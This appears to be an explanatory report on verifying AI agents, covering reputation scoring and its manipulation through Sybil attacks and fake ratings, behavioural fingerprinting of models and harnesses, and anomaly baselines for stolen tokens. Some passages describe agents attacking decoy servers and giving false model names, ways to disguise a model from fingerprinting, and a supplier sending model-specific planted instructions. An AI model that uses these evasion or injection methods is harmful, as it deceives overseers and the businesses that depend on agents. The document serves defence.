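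Most reputation systems for agents rate sellers, because buyers usually take the larger risk. But a server can also look up a caller's reputation. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) gives the example of a merchant deciding whether to serve an unknown buyer.

### Three agents and a formula

A simple way to turn reports into a prediction is the *beta score*, which goes back to a 2002 paper by Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail. For an agent with *g* good reports and *b* bad ones:

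score = (*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2)

The formula adds one imaginary good report and one imaginary bad one, so an unknown agent's score starts at 0.50 and a single report can't move it to 0 or 1.

| Agent | Good reports | Bad reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The purchasing agent, after a long honest record | 98 | 0 | 99/100 = 0.99 |
| A newcomer with ten reports from its own false identities | 10 | 0 | 11/12 = 0.92 |
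| An agent that often cheats | 5 | 20 | 6/27 = 0.22 |
| The same cheat under a new name | 0 | 0 | 1/2 = 0.50 |

The newcomer in the second row has carried out a *Sybil attack*, in which one party creates many identities to gain influence. John Douceur introduced the term in a 2002 paper and argued that a system can't reliably prevent the attack unless a trusted authority certifies identities. The formula doesn't account for who is behind each report, so another 88 false reports would give the newcomer the same score as the purchasing agent. A rival could also use false identities to submit ten bad reports about the purchasing agent, which would lower its score from 0.99 to 0.90.

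The cheat exploits *cheap pseudonyms*, a problem that Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed in 2001. It would need 15 good reports in a row to get its old name's score back to 0.50, but it can have that score immediately by taking a new name.

A rating service could give newcomers a lower starting score, for example by dividing by *g* + *b* + 10 instead. A new name would then score 0.10 and the cheat's old name 0.17, so the cheat would no longer gain by changing names. But an honest newcomer would need eight good reports to reach 0.50, and customers would have little reason to give it the first job. Friedman and Resnick regarded this distrust of newcomers as an unavoidable drawback of letting people change names freely.

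### When cheating pays

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model the choice between keeping a good reputation and exploiting it for short-term gain. Suppose a payments agent handles $10,000 a week for a 2% fee, could steal a whole week's money, and would need $100 to set up a new identity. Stealing would net $9,900, compared with $200 for an honest week. The $9,700 difference equals 48.5 weeks of fees. Leaving aside running costs and interest, cheating pays if the agent can win back the lost business under its new identity in 48 weeks or less.

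A better reputation gives an agent more future income to lose, but it also brings in more business and therefore more money to steal. A high score can make an agent more tempting for its owner or a thief to misuse.

The agent has less reason to cheat if it would forfeit a deposit by doing so. In this example, the deposit would have to be $9,700, or 97% of the weekly volume, to cancel the immediate gain, but it can be smaller if the agent values its future income. However, Gatta and colleagues point out that tying up money also makes honest work less profitable, which can lead an honest agent to put less effort into its service.

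### Trust that passes through other agents

*Transitive trust* gives more weight to reports from agents that other trusted agents trust. One well-known method is EigenTrust, which researchers at Stanford University published in 2003 for file-sharing networks. Each agent *i* divides its trust among the agents that have served it well, so that its shares *c*ᵢⱼ add up to 1. The operator also chooses a few agents to trust from the start and gives each a share *p*ⱼ. It then repeats this calculation until the scores *t* stop changing:

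new *t*ⱼ = (1 − *a*) × Σᵢ *c*ᵢⱼ*t*ᵢ + *a* × *p*ⱼ

The number *a* is the part of all trust that goes back to the operator's chosen agents in each round.

This stops the newcomer with ten false identities. If no honest agent has dealt with any of the eleven identities, no trust reaches them, and they all score zero however much they praise each other and however many more the newcomer creates.

A colluding group can get around this by first doing some honest work. Suppose its members earn 5% of the trust that honest agents give out, and pass all their own trust to each other. If *a* is 0.1, the group ends up with 31% of all trust, about six times the share its honest work earned. If *a* is 0, it eventually gets everything. Setting *a* to 0.5 holds the group to just under 5%, but then the scores depend mainly on whom the operator chose to trust at the start. One member can also do the honest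 work and pass its trust to others that cheat.

Another approach limits how much money can move along a chain of trust. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) gives every link between two agents a capacity and lets a payment through only if the links between buyer and seller have enough unused capacity. In the paper's example, two links lead from honest agents to a group of attackers, each with a capacity of 10, so the honest agents can lose at most 20. The attackers can't raise this limit by inventing more identities and claiming capacities of 1,000 among themselves.

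Each payment reserves capacity along its path. A good or neutral report releases that capacity, and a bad report uses it up permanently. A malicious buyer could therefore file false complaints to destroy the links between honest agents. To limit this damage, the design gives attackers capacity only after they pay honest sellers. If paths can have at most five links, an attacker can destroy at most four dollars of capacity between honest agents for each dollar it pays.

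Zhang and colleagues tested a prototype with up to 10,000 false identities on a network derived from payments on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and losses stayed within the limit. Approving a common payment cost between 4 and 21 cents, which is small compared with the purchasing agent's invoices but large compared with many payments between agents. The 66 million agent transactions studied in *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) were worth $6.1 million in total, or about 9 cents each on average.

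Ramji and colleagues use such payment records to calculate ratings. A seller's rating for each buyer depends on chains of past payments that link the seller to parties the buyer already trusts. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of the buyers' total spending. This was about 23 times as hard as manipulating a standard method that recommends what similar buyers chose.

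Both designs rely on existing connections, so a newcomer that nobody has paid has no rating. In AgentValve, a new seller can get its first link by paying a fee to one of the agents trusted from the start.

### Whom the remedies exclude

Most other remedies make false identities or cheating more expensive, and each one also keeps out some honest agents.

| Remedy | How it hinders an attacker | Whom it may exclude | What an attacker can still do |
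|---|---|---|---|
| Entry fee | Ten false identities cost ten fees | Small operators, and agents that exist only briefly | Pay, if the fraud is worth more than the fees |
| Deposit | A cheat loses money as well as its score | Agents without spare capital | Cheat in ways that are hard to prove |
| Verified owner | A banned owner can't easily return under a new name | People without accepted documents, or with good reasons to stay anonymous | Use someone else's documents or a shell company |
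| Reports tied to payments | Each false report needs a real transaction | Users of free services | Have false identities pay each other |

A deposit system needs someone to decide when an agent has failed. In the Ethereum forum's thread on *ERC-8004*, a developer describes AgentBond, a test system in which agents lock up their own money before they accept work. If the customer complains, reviewers compare the request with what the agent delivered. Two out of three votes decide the case, and an agent that loses forfeits its deposit to the customer. The system works only if attackers can't become reviewers, so it needs its own protection against false identities.

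Proof of payment is weaker evidence than it looks, because colluders who pay each other lose only transaction fees. To address this, Ramji and colleagues propose considering only payments that connect to the buyer's trusted network.

A verified owner is probably the best remedy for the purchasing agent. The manufacturer is a registered company and can vouch for its agent with a certificate. If the agent cheats, the invoicing company can hold the manufacturer to its contract or sue it. That option doesn't exist in open markets where anyone can offer an agent anonymously.

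### ERC-8004 in practice

ERC-8004 is a draft standard for such open markets. It keeps agents' identities and ratings on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers that no single company controls. According to Singh, authors from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed it in August 2025, and its first registries went live on Ethereum in January 2026. An agent's entry can list its MCP and A2A addresses.

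The standard has three parts. The *Identity Registry* gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes it. The *Reputation Registry* stores feedback. A *Validation Registry* would record independent checks of an agent's work, but the developers withdrew it for revision, and it was not part of the official deployment in September 2026.

An earlier draft of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* required reviewers to have an agent's signed permission to leave feedback and limited scores to between 0 and 100. The draft acknowledged that requiring permission only partly reduces spam and that Sybil attacks remain possible. The requirement may also have let agents block critics by refusing permission. The deployed version dropped both rules. Any account except those of an agent's owner and operators can now rate the agent, but owners can get around this restriction by opening another account.

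Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid description that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
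| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no feedback after removing flagged reviewers' reports | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers traced which account had first sent money to each reviewer's account and flagged reviewers whose funding led back to the same source. Shared funding suggests coordination but doesn't prove it, because one employer or exchange may fund the accounts of people who act independently. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, giving the same scores and labels, which looks more like automation than independent opinion. On BNB Smart Chain, the researchers flagged 45 of the 76 reviewers, and those 45 had written 96.3% of the feedback.

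Some of the flagged feedback was negative. Among agents that also had other feedback, removing the flagged reports lowered the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9.1 points on BNB Smart Chain.

The missing proof of payment is a more serious problem than the flagged reviewers, because identifying it doesn't require guessing who controls an account. Reviewers can attach this proof, but the standard doesn't require it, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments that reviewers hadn't mentioned. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers had never sent the kind of payment that agents there normally use, and those reviewers had written 94.9% of the feedback.

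The registry's built-in summary is a plain average of the reviews the user selects. Since nothing effectively limits the size of a rating, one report can move an agent's average to any value. The most-rated agent had 1,552 reports averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to 0. Limiting ratings to 100 would prevent this, but one more top rating would still lift the median agent's average above 90. Manipulating the beta score would take more false reports, but the fees for 98 of them on Base total about 26 cents.

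In the standard's defence, its purpose is to publish raw reports in one format so that others can filter them and calculate better ratings, not to provide reliable scores itself. Singh recommends counting only reviews that come from known clients or include proof of payment. But at most 0.6% of the reports on any of the three blockchains included proof of payment, so filtering by it would have left very few.

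EigenTrust would also have little data to use. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* finds that ordinary accounts wrote most of the feedback and that registered agents rarely rated each other.

Among agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could identify, the median had received 70 cents. The median manipulation cost 1/259 of that amount. The researchers did not establish whether false ratings caused any losses. They recommend requiring evidence for each report, replacing the average with a median, and limiting the influence of each owner rather than each account. With a median, attackers would need about half of an agent's reports to control the result, which would still be cheap for an agent with only four.

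### Vouching and trust thresholds

A server can accept agents that someone it trusts has vouched for, instead of adding up reports from strangers. *ERC-8107* (Bryan, 2025) proposes a registry for such endorsements that uses human-readable names from the Ethereum Name Service. The invoicing company would choose a *gatekeeper*, perhaps an industry association. The company would accept the purchasing agent if a chain of endorsements led from the gatekeeper to the agent and every endorsement met a minimum level, either "marginal" or "full".

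An agent can get in only if it is endorsed by someone on a chain that starts at the gatekeeper, so false identities can't get in just by endorsing each other. Unlike in OpenPGP, the email encryption standard on which the design is based, many weak endorsements don't add up to a strong one. The gatekeeper can also deny an agent, which blocks every chain through that agent regardless of who else endorses it.

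If the supplier's agent is on a valid chain and carelessly vouches for an impostor, that one endorsement lets the impostor in, and the impostor may be able to bring in others. The chain's links have no capacity limits, unlike those in AgentValve, so there is no fixed limit on the loss.

*Trust thresholds* require higher scores for riskier tasks. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) describes a central service that scores each agent on measures such as response time, cost, monitoring data and how often its cryptographic proofs pass verification. The agent that assigns work sets a minimum score for each task. If the invoicing company applied such thresholds to the beta score, it might require 0.50 to read an invoice and 0.95 to approve one. The newcomer with ten false reports could then read invoices but not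 approve them.

An agent whose score drops below a general minimum automatically loses its credentials and can no longer connect. This removes a misbehaving agent quickly, but it also lets attackers shut out an honest agent by lowering its score. Basing the score on measurements instead of public reviews makes this attack harder. The score covers both honesty and efficiency, so an honest agent that is slow and expensive might also lose its access. Budzyn and colleagues give no formula for the score and report no tests of it.

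### Stolen, sold and outdated reputations

A thief who copies the purchasing agent's private key inherits its score of 0.99. A long record also makes the score slow to change. If the thief cheats ten customers and all complain, the score is still 99/110, or 0.90. It takes 98 bad reports to bring the score down to 0.50.

A rating service can give recent reports more weight. If each new report counts for 10% of the score and the old score for 90%, seven bad reports in a row lower the agent's score from 0.99 to below 0.50. But the cheat with a score of 0.22 could also recover with five good reports instead of 15.

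The thief can also damage other agents' reputations. QuickNode explains that ERC-8004 takes a reviewer's address from the account that submits the review. Anyone with that account's key can therefore post reviews in its owner's name, and a system that gives more weight to trusted reviewers will weight the thief's reviews as if the owner had written them.

An impostor may be able to acquire another agent's reputation without stealing anything. ERC-8004 identities are transferable, so an attacker can buy one with a good history. Under Bryan's proposal, endorsements belong to an agent's name rather than to its owner. If the manufacturer lets its agent's name lapse, whoever registers it next inherits every endorsement still in force. Bryan recommends that endorsements for high-stakes work expire within 90 days, and that those who rely on them check whether the name has been re-registered.

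An honest agent can also lose a record it has earned. A developer in the forum thread describes a company whose payments go through a regulated custodian. The custodian signs them with its own key, so the agent's history builds up under that key, and the company loses that history if it changes custodians.

An update to the model can change how an agent behaves even if its owner and key stay the same, and older reports then no longer describe its behavior. Another participant in the *ERC-8004* thread objected that neither A2A nor ERC-8004 makes the model part of an agent's signed identity. A rating service could reset an agent's score whenever its owner reports a new model, but this would penalize honest owners and let those who don't report the change keep their scores.

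## Identifying the model and software from behaviour

An MCP request doesn't include the name of the model behind it, but a server may be able to infer the model from how the caller acts. A *fingerprint* is a pattern of behaviour that distinguishes one model or harness from others. Research groups found in 2026 that they could often use fingerprints to identify the right model from a list of one or two dozen. Fingerprints are useful for checking a claim about the model but are weak evidence of who is calling.

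### Why models and harnesses leave fingerprints

Models differ most visibly on questions where no answer is better than another. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) asked four models to pick a colour of the rainbow, 20 times each. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash always chose red, while GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude-Sonnet-5 always chose blue.

Companies train their models on different data and with different methods, so the models develop many different habits. They word the same change request differently, tend to choose different tools when several would work equally well, and take different amounts of time to decide on a step. After an error, one model may resend the call while another looks for the cause.

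The harness also affects an agent's behaviour because it carries out the model's requests. If a model requests four tool calls in one step, some harnesses send them all at once and others wait for each result before sending the next. Harnesses also set different time limits on commands, and some hide passwords from the model.

### What the observer sees and asks

In *active* fingerprinting, the observer chooses what the model responds to, while in *passive* fingerprinting the observer watches it respond to someone else's instructions. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) adds the term *blind* for an observer who can't read the model's output and sees only its effects, such as the requests that reach a server. The invoice server is normally a passive and blind observer, because the manager instructs the agent and the conversation stays with the host. But the invoicing company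 designs its own tools, so it can require callers to supply input that reveals more about them.

Results also depend on what the observer is trying to find out. Choosing from a known list of models is easiest, because the observer takes the closest match, however poor. If callers may run models that aren't on the list, the observer also has to recognize when none of them fits. To verify a single claim, for example that a service runs GPT-5.4, the observer needs only a trusted copy of that model for comparison.

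### How well one question separates two models

Pasquini and colleagues call each point where a service takes input from a caller a *gate*. They rate a gate *g* by how well it separates configurations, meaning combinations of a model and a harness:

δ(*g*) = average of TV(*P*, *Q*) over all pairs of different configurations

*P* and *Q* are the probabilities with which the two configurations give each possible answer *x*, and TV is the *total variation distance* between them:

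TV(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σₓ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

The total variation distance (TV) is 0 if both configurations give each answer with the same probability and 1 if they never give the same answer. If both configurations are equally likely beforehand, an observer who sees one answer can identify the right one with probability at most (1 + TV)/2.

Two questions that Yan and colleagues put to four models, again 20 times each, show how much the wording matters:

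| Model | "Which animal is the most iconic symbol of Africa?" | "Choose one African animal." |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Lion 20 | Giraffe 20 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | Lion 20 | Elephant 18, giraffe 2 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | Lion 20 | Zebra 17, lion 3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Lion 20 | Lion 20 |

With these shares as the probabilities, δ is 0 for the question about the most iconic animal, so answers to it don't help tell the models apart. For the neutral question, the distance is 0.9 between GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude-Sonnet-5, 0.85 between Gemini-3.7-Flash and Kimi-K2.6, and 1 for the other four pairs. The average is 0.96.

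Free text has too many possible answers to list, so Pasquini and colleagues could not calculate δ directly. They used AI agents to design decoy services, simulated attacks on those services, and revised the designs according to how well another AI agent could tell the attackers apart.

### What a service can learn about its callers

One of the resulting decoys is an MCP server that appears to hold login keys for electrical substations. To open a session, the caller must state which model it runs. The server then requests three pieces of writing, including a log entry and a risk assessment, before it releases the fake keys. Pasquini and colleagues tested this server and a similar A2A service on 15 models, which attacked them through several harnesses.

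The researchers identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs, mostly because agents gave their model's name. Agents often tried false names first, usually those of retired models, and one run of Grok-4.6 sent 69 different strings. The researchers therefore used the first plausible name that wasn't on a list of common false ones. This rule alone identified the right model in 88% of runs on the MCP server and 90% on the A2A service.

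If a run included no usable name, the researchers counted short sequences of characters in each text and looked for the known model with the most similar counts. On its own, this method was right in 36% to 54% of runs, which is far below 90% but far above the roughly 7% expected from guessing among 15 models.

A declared name can also reveal a model that the observer has never tested. When the researchers put some of their decoys on the internet, they recorded a real attack by DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek Harness, neither of which they had tested. The MCP decoy relies on the opening handshake, which the July 2026 revision removed. A server could presumably require the same information in the capabilities that clients now send with every request.

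Asking a model directly is much less reliable. Yan and colleagues asked 25 models to identify themselves, ten times each, and only 20 of the 250 replies gave the exact name. All ten replies from DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the name gpt-4o-mini. Agents in the decoy experiments may have done better because a harness's settings often include the model's name, and because the decoys rejected implausible names.

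CAPTA avoids self-reports altogether. It replaces the puzzle with which a website checks for humans with multiple-choice questions about preferences. The service first records how often each known model picks each option. It then scores each model *m* by how well it predicts the caller's answers:

score(*m*) = Σᵢ log *P*(answer *i* | *m*)

The method adds one imaginary choice to each option to avoid probabilities of zero. Suppose a question has eight options and the service has recorded 50 answers from each model. An option that a model chose every time gets a probability of 51/58, and one it never chose gets 1/58. A single answer can therefore change the odds between two models by a factor of 51.

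Yan and colleagues used ten questions to identify 25 models with an average accuracy of 99.0%, and 93.4% for the hardest model. The test answers came from the same round of collection as the reference answers, which probably raised the accuracy. In a more realistic test, four widely used agents, each run with seven different models, answered the questions while fetching data from a service. Thirty answers per agent gave 99.7% accuracy, though there were only seven models to choose from.

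A website can also watch an agent's behaviour without asking it anything. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models look up facts on Wikipedia and shop on Amazon through the same harness. A script in each page recorded clicks, scrolling, keystrokes and the pauses between them, and the researchers trained a classifier to identify the model from 41 features of these records. They report F1, a score that falls when the classifier wrongly attributes sessions to a model or misses that model's own sessions.

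The best F1 for a single model was about 96%, but the average over all 14 was between 73% and 79%, depending on the task. Accuracy fell as the number of candidate models grew, from about 97% with two to roughly 75% with 14. Pauses were the most informative features.

The classifier needed many actions to work well. Its average F1 was 0.27 after ten recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. The purchasing agent may need only a `tools/list` request and one tool call to approve an invoice. The F1 scores don't apply directly to MCP, because its calls contain different evidence from clicks, but two requests are unlikely to reveal much unless the server requires extra input.

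### Recognizing the harness

For harnesses, Pasquini and colleagues built a decoy that asks the caller nothing about itself. It poses as a system for updating remote machines, and its log appears to leak three credentials. Some harnesses shorten anything that looks like a secret before the model reads it:

| Harness | Password in a web address | Two-part token | Three-part token |
|---|---|---|---|
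| Hermes Agent | Unchanged | Shortened | Shortened |
| OpenClaw | Shortened | Unchanged | Shortened |
| OpenCode | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Claude Code | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |

If the caller tries to log in with a shortened token, the model must have received it in that form. The decoy also holds one request open for 150 seconds and records when the caller gives up or moves on. It delays its answers to several short requests to show whether the harness sends them together or one at a time. These two tests help distinguish OpenCode from Claude Code, which treat secrets the same way.

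The researchers identified the right harness in 92% of runs, using rules they had written from the harnesses' source code before the test. In about half of those successes, the evidence was only suggestive. For example, a model can set its own time limit, which hides the harness's. Claude Code also ran with only one model, Claude Opus 5, which no other harness used, so some of the behaviour attributed to Claude Code may come from the model.

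Such a decoy is reasonable against intruders, but an invoicing company could hardly use it on its customers, because it leaks fake passwords to them and makes them wait two and a half minutes.

The harness also affects how well an observer can identify the model. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained classifiers on six models in one harness and tested them on the same models in another. F1 fell from about 0.8 to between 0.10 and 0.21, which is no better than guessing. Training on both harnesses restored it to between 0.74 and 0.81. Identification from written text seems to depend much less on the harness. In the decoy experiments, it lost at most four percentage points when the training data excluded the attacker's harness.

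### Tests that require control of the agent

An auditor who can give the agent instructions and inspect its tool calls can test how it handles errors. In *AgentTrace*, Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026) told agents to copy awkward strings, some with invisible characters, into a tool's arguments. The models often produced invalid data, received an error message and tried again. Llama-3-8B tended to cut the string short and fail repeatedly, while the larger Llama-3-70B more often encoded the difficult character correctly.

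The sequence of repairs was much more informative than the first failure. The two Llama models use the same *tokenizer*, the component that splits text into the pieces a model processes, so they tended to fail in the same way at first. The method could distinguish them no better than chance from the first outcome alone, but did so 93% of the time with the whole sequence. Over all six models, accuracy was 96.0% with 50 strings and 92.8% with ten. However, the models were all fairly old, and software that automatically corrects the format of tool calls could remove much of the signal.

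Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, tested coding agents with a method called LIDAR. The agent does six short programming tasks, arranged in three pairs:

- It fixes a bug, once with an instruction to run the tests and once without.
- It runs tests that work normally in one version and fail temporarily in the other.
- It follows a written specification that agrees with the supplied tests in one version and contradicts one of them in the other.

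The auditor runs the harness on their own machine and records every action, including whether the agent checks its work after the last edit. LIDAR identified the correct model from a list of 24 in 91% to 99% of trials, depending on which of three harnesses the agent used. Each harness needed its own reference data.

This suits a company that runs a coding agent and suspects its provider of substituting a cheaper model. The invoicing company can't use it on a customer's agent, because the company doesn't control the agent's tasks or the machine the agent runs on.

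### Unknown models and single claims

LIDAR's accuracy fell when the caller could be a model outside the reference list. The researchers put 16 models on the list and held back four others for the final trial. LIDAR correctly identified 71% to 76% of samples from the listed models, but wrongly accepted 12% to 15% of samples from the unlisted models as coming from listed ones.

A detector may struggle to flag a model as unknown, even if it could easily identify that model after training on it. Lugoloobi and colleagues identified Seed-2.0-Lite more reliably than almost any other model. But when they left it out of the training data, their detector did worse than chance at flagging it as unknown on three of the four sets of tasks.

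If the question is only whether a service runs the model it claims to, the auditor can compare it with a trusted copy. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, do this with tool choices. They give the model 20 tasks, each with several equivalent tools, such as calendars from different companies, and repeat each task 50 times. They then add up the squared differences between the two sets of choices:

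*T* = Σ (share in the trusted copy − share in the tested service)²

To find out how large *T* could get by chance, the test mixes the answers from both sources, splits them at random and recalculates *T*, repeating this 1,000 times. The service fails if its actual *T* is larger than 95% of these values.

Among 36 models that the researchers ran themselves, AgentProv rejected all 630 pairs of different models and accepted all 36 comparisons of a model with itself. It also coped fairly well with hidden instructions that a provider adds to every request. In 15 trials where the model was genuine but had different hidden instructions, AgentProv raised one false alarm, while two text-based tests raised ten and eight. A full audit takes 1,000 queries and costs well under a dollar at typical prices.

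The percentages in the following table are not directly comparable, because the studies used different models and tasks:

| Study | What the observer must control | Evidence | Candidates | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues, *Say Shibboleth* | A decoy service that offers something the agent wants | Declared names and writing | 15 models | 90–92% accuracy |
| The same study | A decoy service with planted secrets and delays | Handling of secrets, time limits and parallel calls | 4 harnesses | 92% accuracy |
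| Yan and colleagues, CAPTA | A service that can demand answers first | Multiple-choice preferences | 25 models | 99.0% accuracy with 10 questions |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues, *Known By Their Actions* | A web page | Clicks, keystrokes and pauses | 14 models | Average F1 of 73–79% |
| Zhao and colleagues, AgentTrace | The agent's instructions, with access to its tool calls and errors | Repair of failed calls | 6 models | 96.0% accuracy with 50 strings |
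| Wang and colleagues, LIDAR | The agent's tasks, harness and machine | Full record of actions | 24 models | 91–99% accuracy |
| Wang and colleagues, AgentProv | Queries to the service and to a trusted copy | Choice between equivalent tools | One claimed model | Rejected all 630 mismatched pairs |

None of these studies tested honest clients making ordinary calls to an MCP server, which is the case that matters to the invoicing company.

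### Concealment and noise

Declared names are the easiest evidence to falsify. When Pasquini and colleagues instructed six models to give a false name, accuracy based on names fell from 95% to 8%. The combined method did just as badly, because it accepts any plausible name. Accuracy based on writing fell only from 81% to 77%. The combined method recovered to 79% once the researchers ignored the names of models for which they had no writing samples. An attacker who used the name of a model with samples would still get past this rule.

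Disguising behaviour takes more effort. Random delays between actions made the browser classifier much less accurate, as did instructing every model to follow the same browsing procedure. In both cases, the classifier regained most of its accuracy when Lugoloobi and colleagues retrained it on disguised sessions. With the fixed procedure, tested on four models, F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.44, then rose to 0.96 after retraining.

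Retraining works this well only if the defender has labelled examples of the disguise. The researchers had them because they had created the disguise. An invoicing company attacked by a disguised agent would have to guess how the disguise worked before it could produce similar examples. The calculation takes about three seconds for 14 models, but collecting the study's original data took about three days and $2,890 in fees to model providers.

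One model can also imitate another to some extent. In the *AgentProv* study, a small model trained to copy a larger one's tool choices passed as the larger one on tasks it had practised but failed on new ones, so an auditor should keep some tasks secret. A provider can answer some requests with the real model and the rest with a cheaper one. In two tests of this, the mixture passed once the real model handled 40% or 50% of requests. Wang and colleagues did not test LIDAR against deliberate imitation.

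### From a fingerprint to an identity

If the manufacturer has told the invoicing company which model and harness the manufacturer's purchasing agent uses, and several reliable tests point to another model, the invoicing company has good reason to doubt that statement. The tests can't be used this way if the manufacturer has made no such statement.

Even a well-founded mismatch doesn't prove that the client is an impostor. The vendor may have updated the model, or the product may send simple tasks to a cheaper one. In either case, the real purchasing agent is still calling, and only its description is wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that a failed AgentProv test does not prove substitution or misconduct, since the provider's settings can also affect tool choices.

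Even a perfect fingerprint would only show that the caller is one of many clients with the same combination of software and model. OpenClaw alone has more than 12.6 million downloads a month, according to Yan and colleagues, and many of its users presumably choose the same few models. A fingerprint is therefore not enough for the invoice server, which has to recognize one particular client.

How much a match is worth also depends on the thief. Suppose a test recognizes the purchasing agent's combination 90% of the time and wrongly reports it for 1% of other callers. A thief who has stolen the agent's token and picks at random from ten equally common combinations has this chance of matching:

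0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01 ≈ 0.10

If the thief runs a different combination of model and harness, the real agent is about nine times as likely to match as the thief. But if the thief runs the same combination, which may only require installing the same product, both match 90% of the time and the test can't distinguish them. A better test wouldn't help, because the two callers have the same model and harness.

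A planted instruction doesn't change the fingerprint either. To notice that the real agent is acting unusually, an observer needs a record of that agent's past behaviour.

A fingerprint also can't replace attestation, because it isn't tied to a key and describes only the calls it was taken from. Wang and colleagues therefore call LIDAR's verdicts "behavioral evidence, not remote attestation".

### The cost to privacy

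Fingerprinting can also expose the people behind agents. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (October 2025), Zhang, Deng and colleagues examined encrypted traffic between users and 50 AI agents. They couldn't read the messages, but they could identify the agent from the size and timing of the data with an F1 of 0.866.

They then guessed each person's occupation, from 12 broad groups, using the mix of agents that person relied on. The right group was among the top three guesses for 73.9% of simulated users, and for 69.1% of 49 real people, based on their stated preferences. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Someone who watches the manufacturer's network might learn which departments use agents, and for what.

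A server that identifies its callers' models can also misuse the result. Lugoloobi and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both present their methods as ones a hostile service could use. Different models are vulnerable to different planted instructions, so a malicious supplier could find out which model the purchasing agent runs and then send it a quote written to deceive that model. The supplier would send other visitors a harmless version, which would make the attack hard for an outside auditor to find.

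## Detecting a known client that behaves abnormally

A thief who copies the purchasing agent's token passes every check on the token, and if the thief runs the same product as the agent, the fingerprint matches too. But the thief may not know how this agent normally uses the invoice server. The server can compare each new session with a *behavioural baseline*, a record of how one known client normally acts. The comparison can also catch the genuine agent doing something it has never done.

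### What goes into a baseline

The invoicing company can build a baseline from its own server's logs:

| Feature | Normal for the purchasing agent | Possible warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tools used | Reads and approves invoices | Exports all invoices |
| Order of calls | Reads an invoice before approving it | Approves without reading |
| Arguments | Known suppliers, amounts up to $8,000 | An unknown company, $40,000 |
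| Data volume | Under 100 kilobytes per session | 200 megabytes |
| Hours | A few sessions an hour, day and night | Fifty sessions in ten minutes |
| Network origin | The manufacturer's cloud addresses | An address on Tor |

The Drift thieves would probably have stood out by their network origin, the last row of the table. This signal is less useful if the agent runs on its vendor's machines, because all the vendor's customers then share the same addresses.

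The company must also decide whose behavior each baseline describes. One client ID may cover thousands of users of a desktop product, so a separate baseline for each combination of user account and client ID works better than one per client ID. If several programs share an API key, the baseline mixes their behavior and almost anything looks normal. A baseline gives no warning about a false client that an attacker has just registered, because that client has no history.

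Microsoft sells this kind of detection for agents that use its identity platform. According to Microsoft, the system learns an agent's normal activity and flags the agent if it signs in unusually often, targets resources it doesn't usually access, or tries to reach ones it has no permission for. Microsoft's description gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

### Scoring the purchasing agent's calls

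A simple method scores each call by how often it has followed the previous one. Suppose the invoice server has five tools: `list_invoices`, `get_invoice`, `approve_invoice`, `change_payee` and `export_invoices`. MCP no longer has sessions of its own, so the server counts calls under one token as a session until there is a gap of 30 minutes. Its log holds 994 earlier sessions of the purchasing agent. The probability of each step is:

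P(next | previous) = (times this step occurred + 1) / (all steps from the previous call + 6)

The 6 stands for the five tools and the end of the session. As in the CAPTA test, adding 1 to each count avoids probabilities of zero. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses the same kind of counting to estimate how reliably agents finish their tasks.

| Previous | Next | Times | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
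| Start | `get_invoice` | 795 | 796/1,000 = 0.796 |
| Start | `list_invoices` | 199 | 200/1,000 = 0.200 |
| `list_invoices` | `get_invoice` | 199 | 200/205 = 0.976 |
| `get_invoice` | `approve_invoice` | 899 | 900/1,000 = 0.900 |
| `get_invoice` | End | 95 | 96/1,000 = 0.096 |
| `get_invoice` | `change_payee` | 0 | 1/1,000 = 0.001 |
| `approve_invoice` | End | 899 | 900/905 = 0.994 |

The session's score is the sum of the negative logarithms, so rare steps add a lot and common ones almost nothing:

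score = −Σ ln P(next | previous)

| Session | Probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Get, approve | 0.796, 0.900, 0.994 | 0.3 |
| List, get, approve | 0.200, 0.976, 0.900, 0.994 | 1.7 |
| List, get, stop | 0.200, 0.976, 0.096 | 4.0 |
| Get, change payee, approve | 0.796, 0.001, 0.167, 0.994 | 8.9 |

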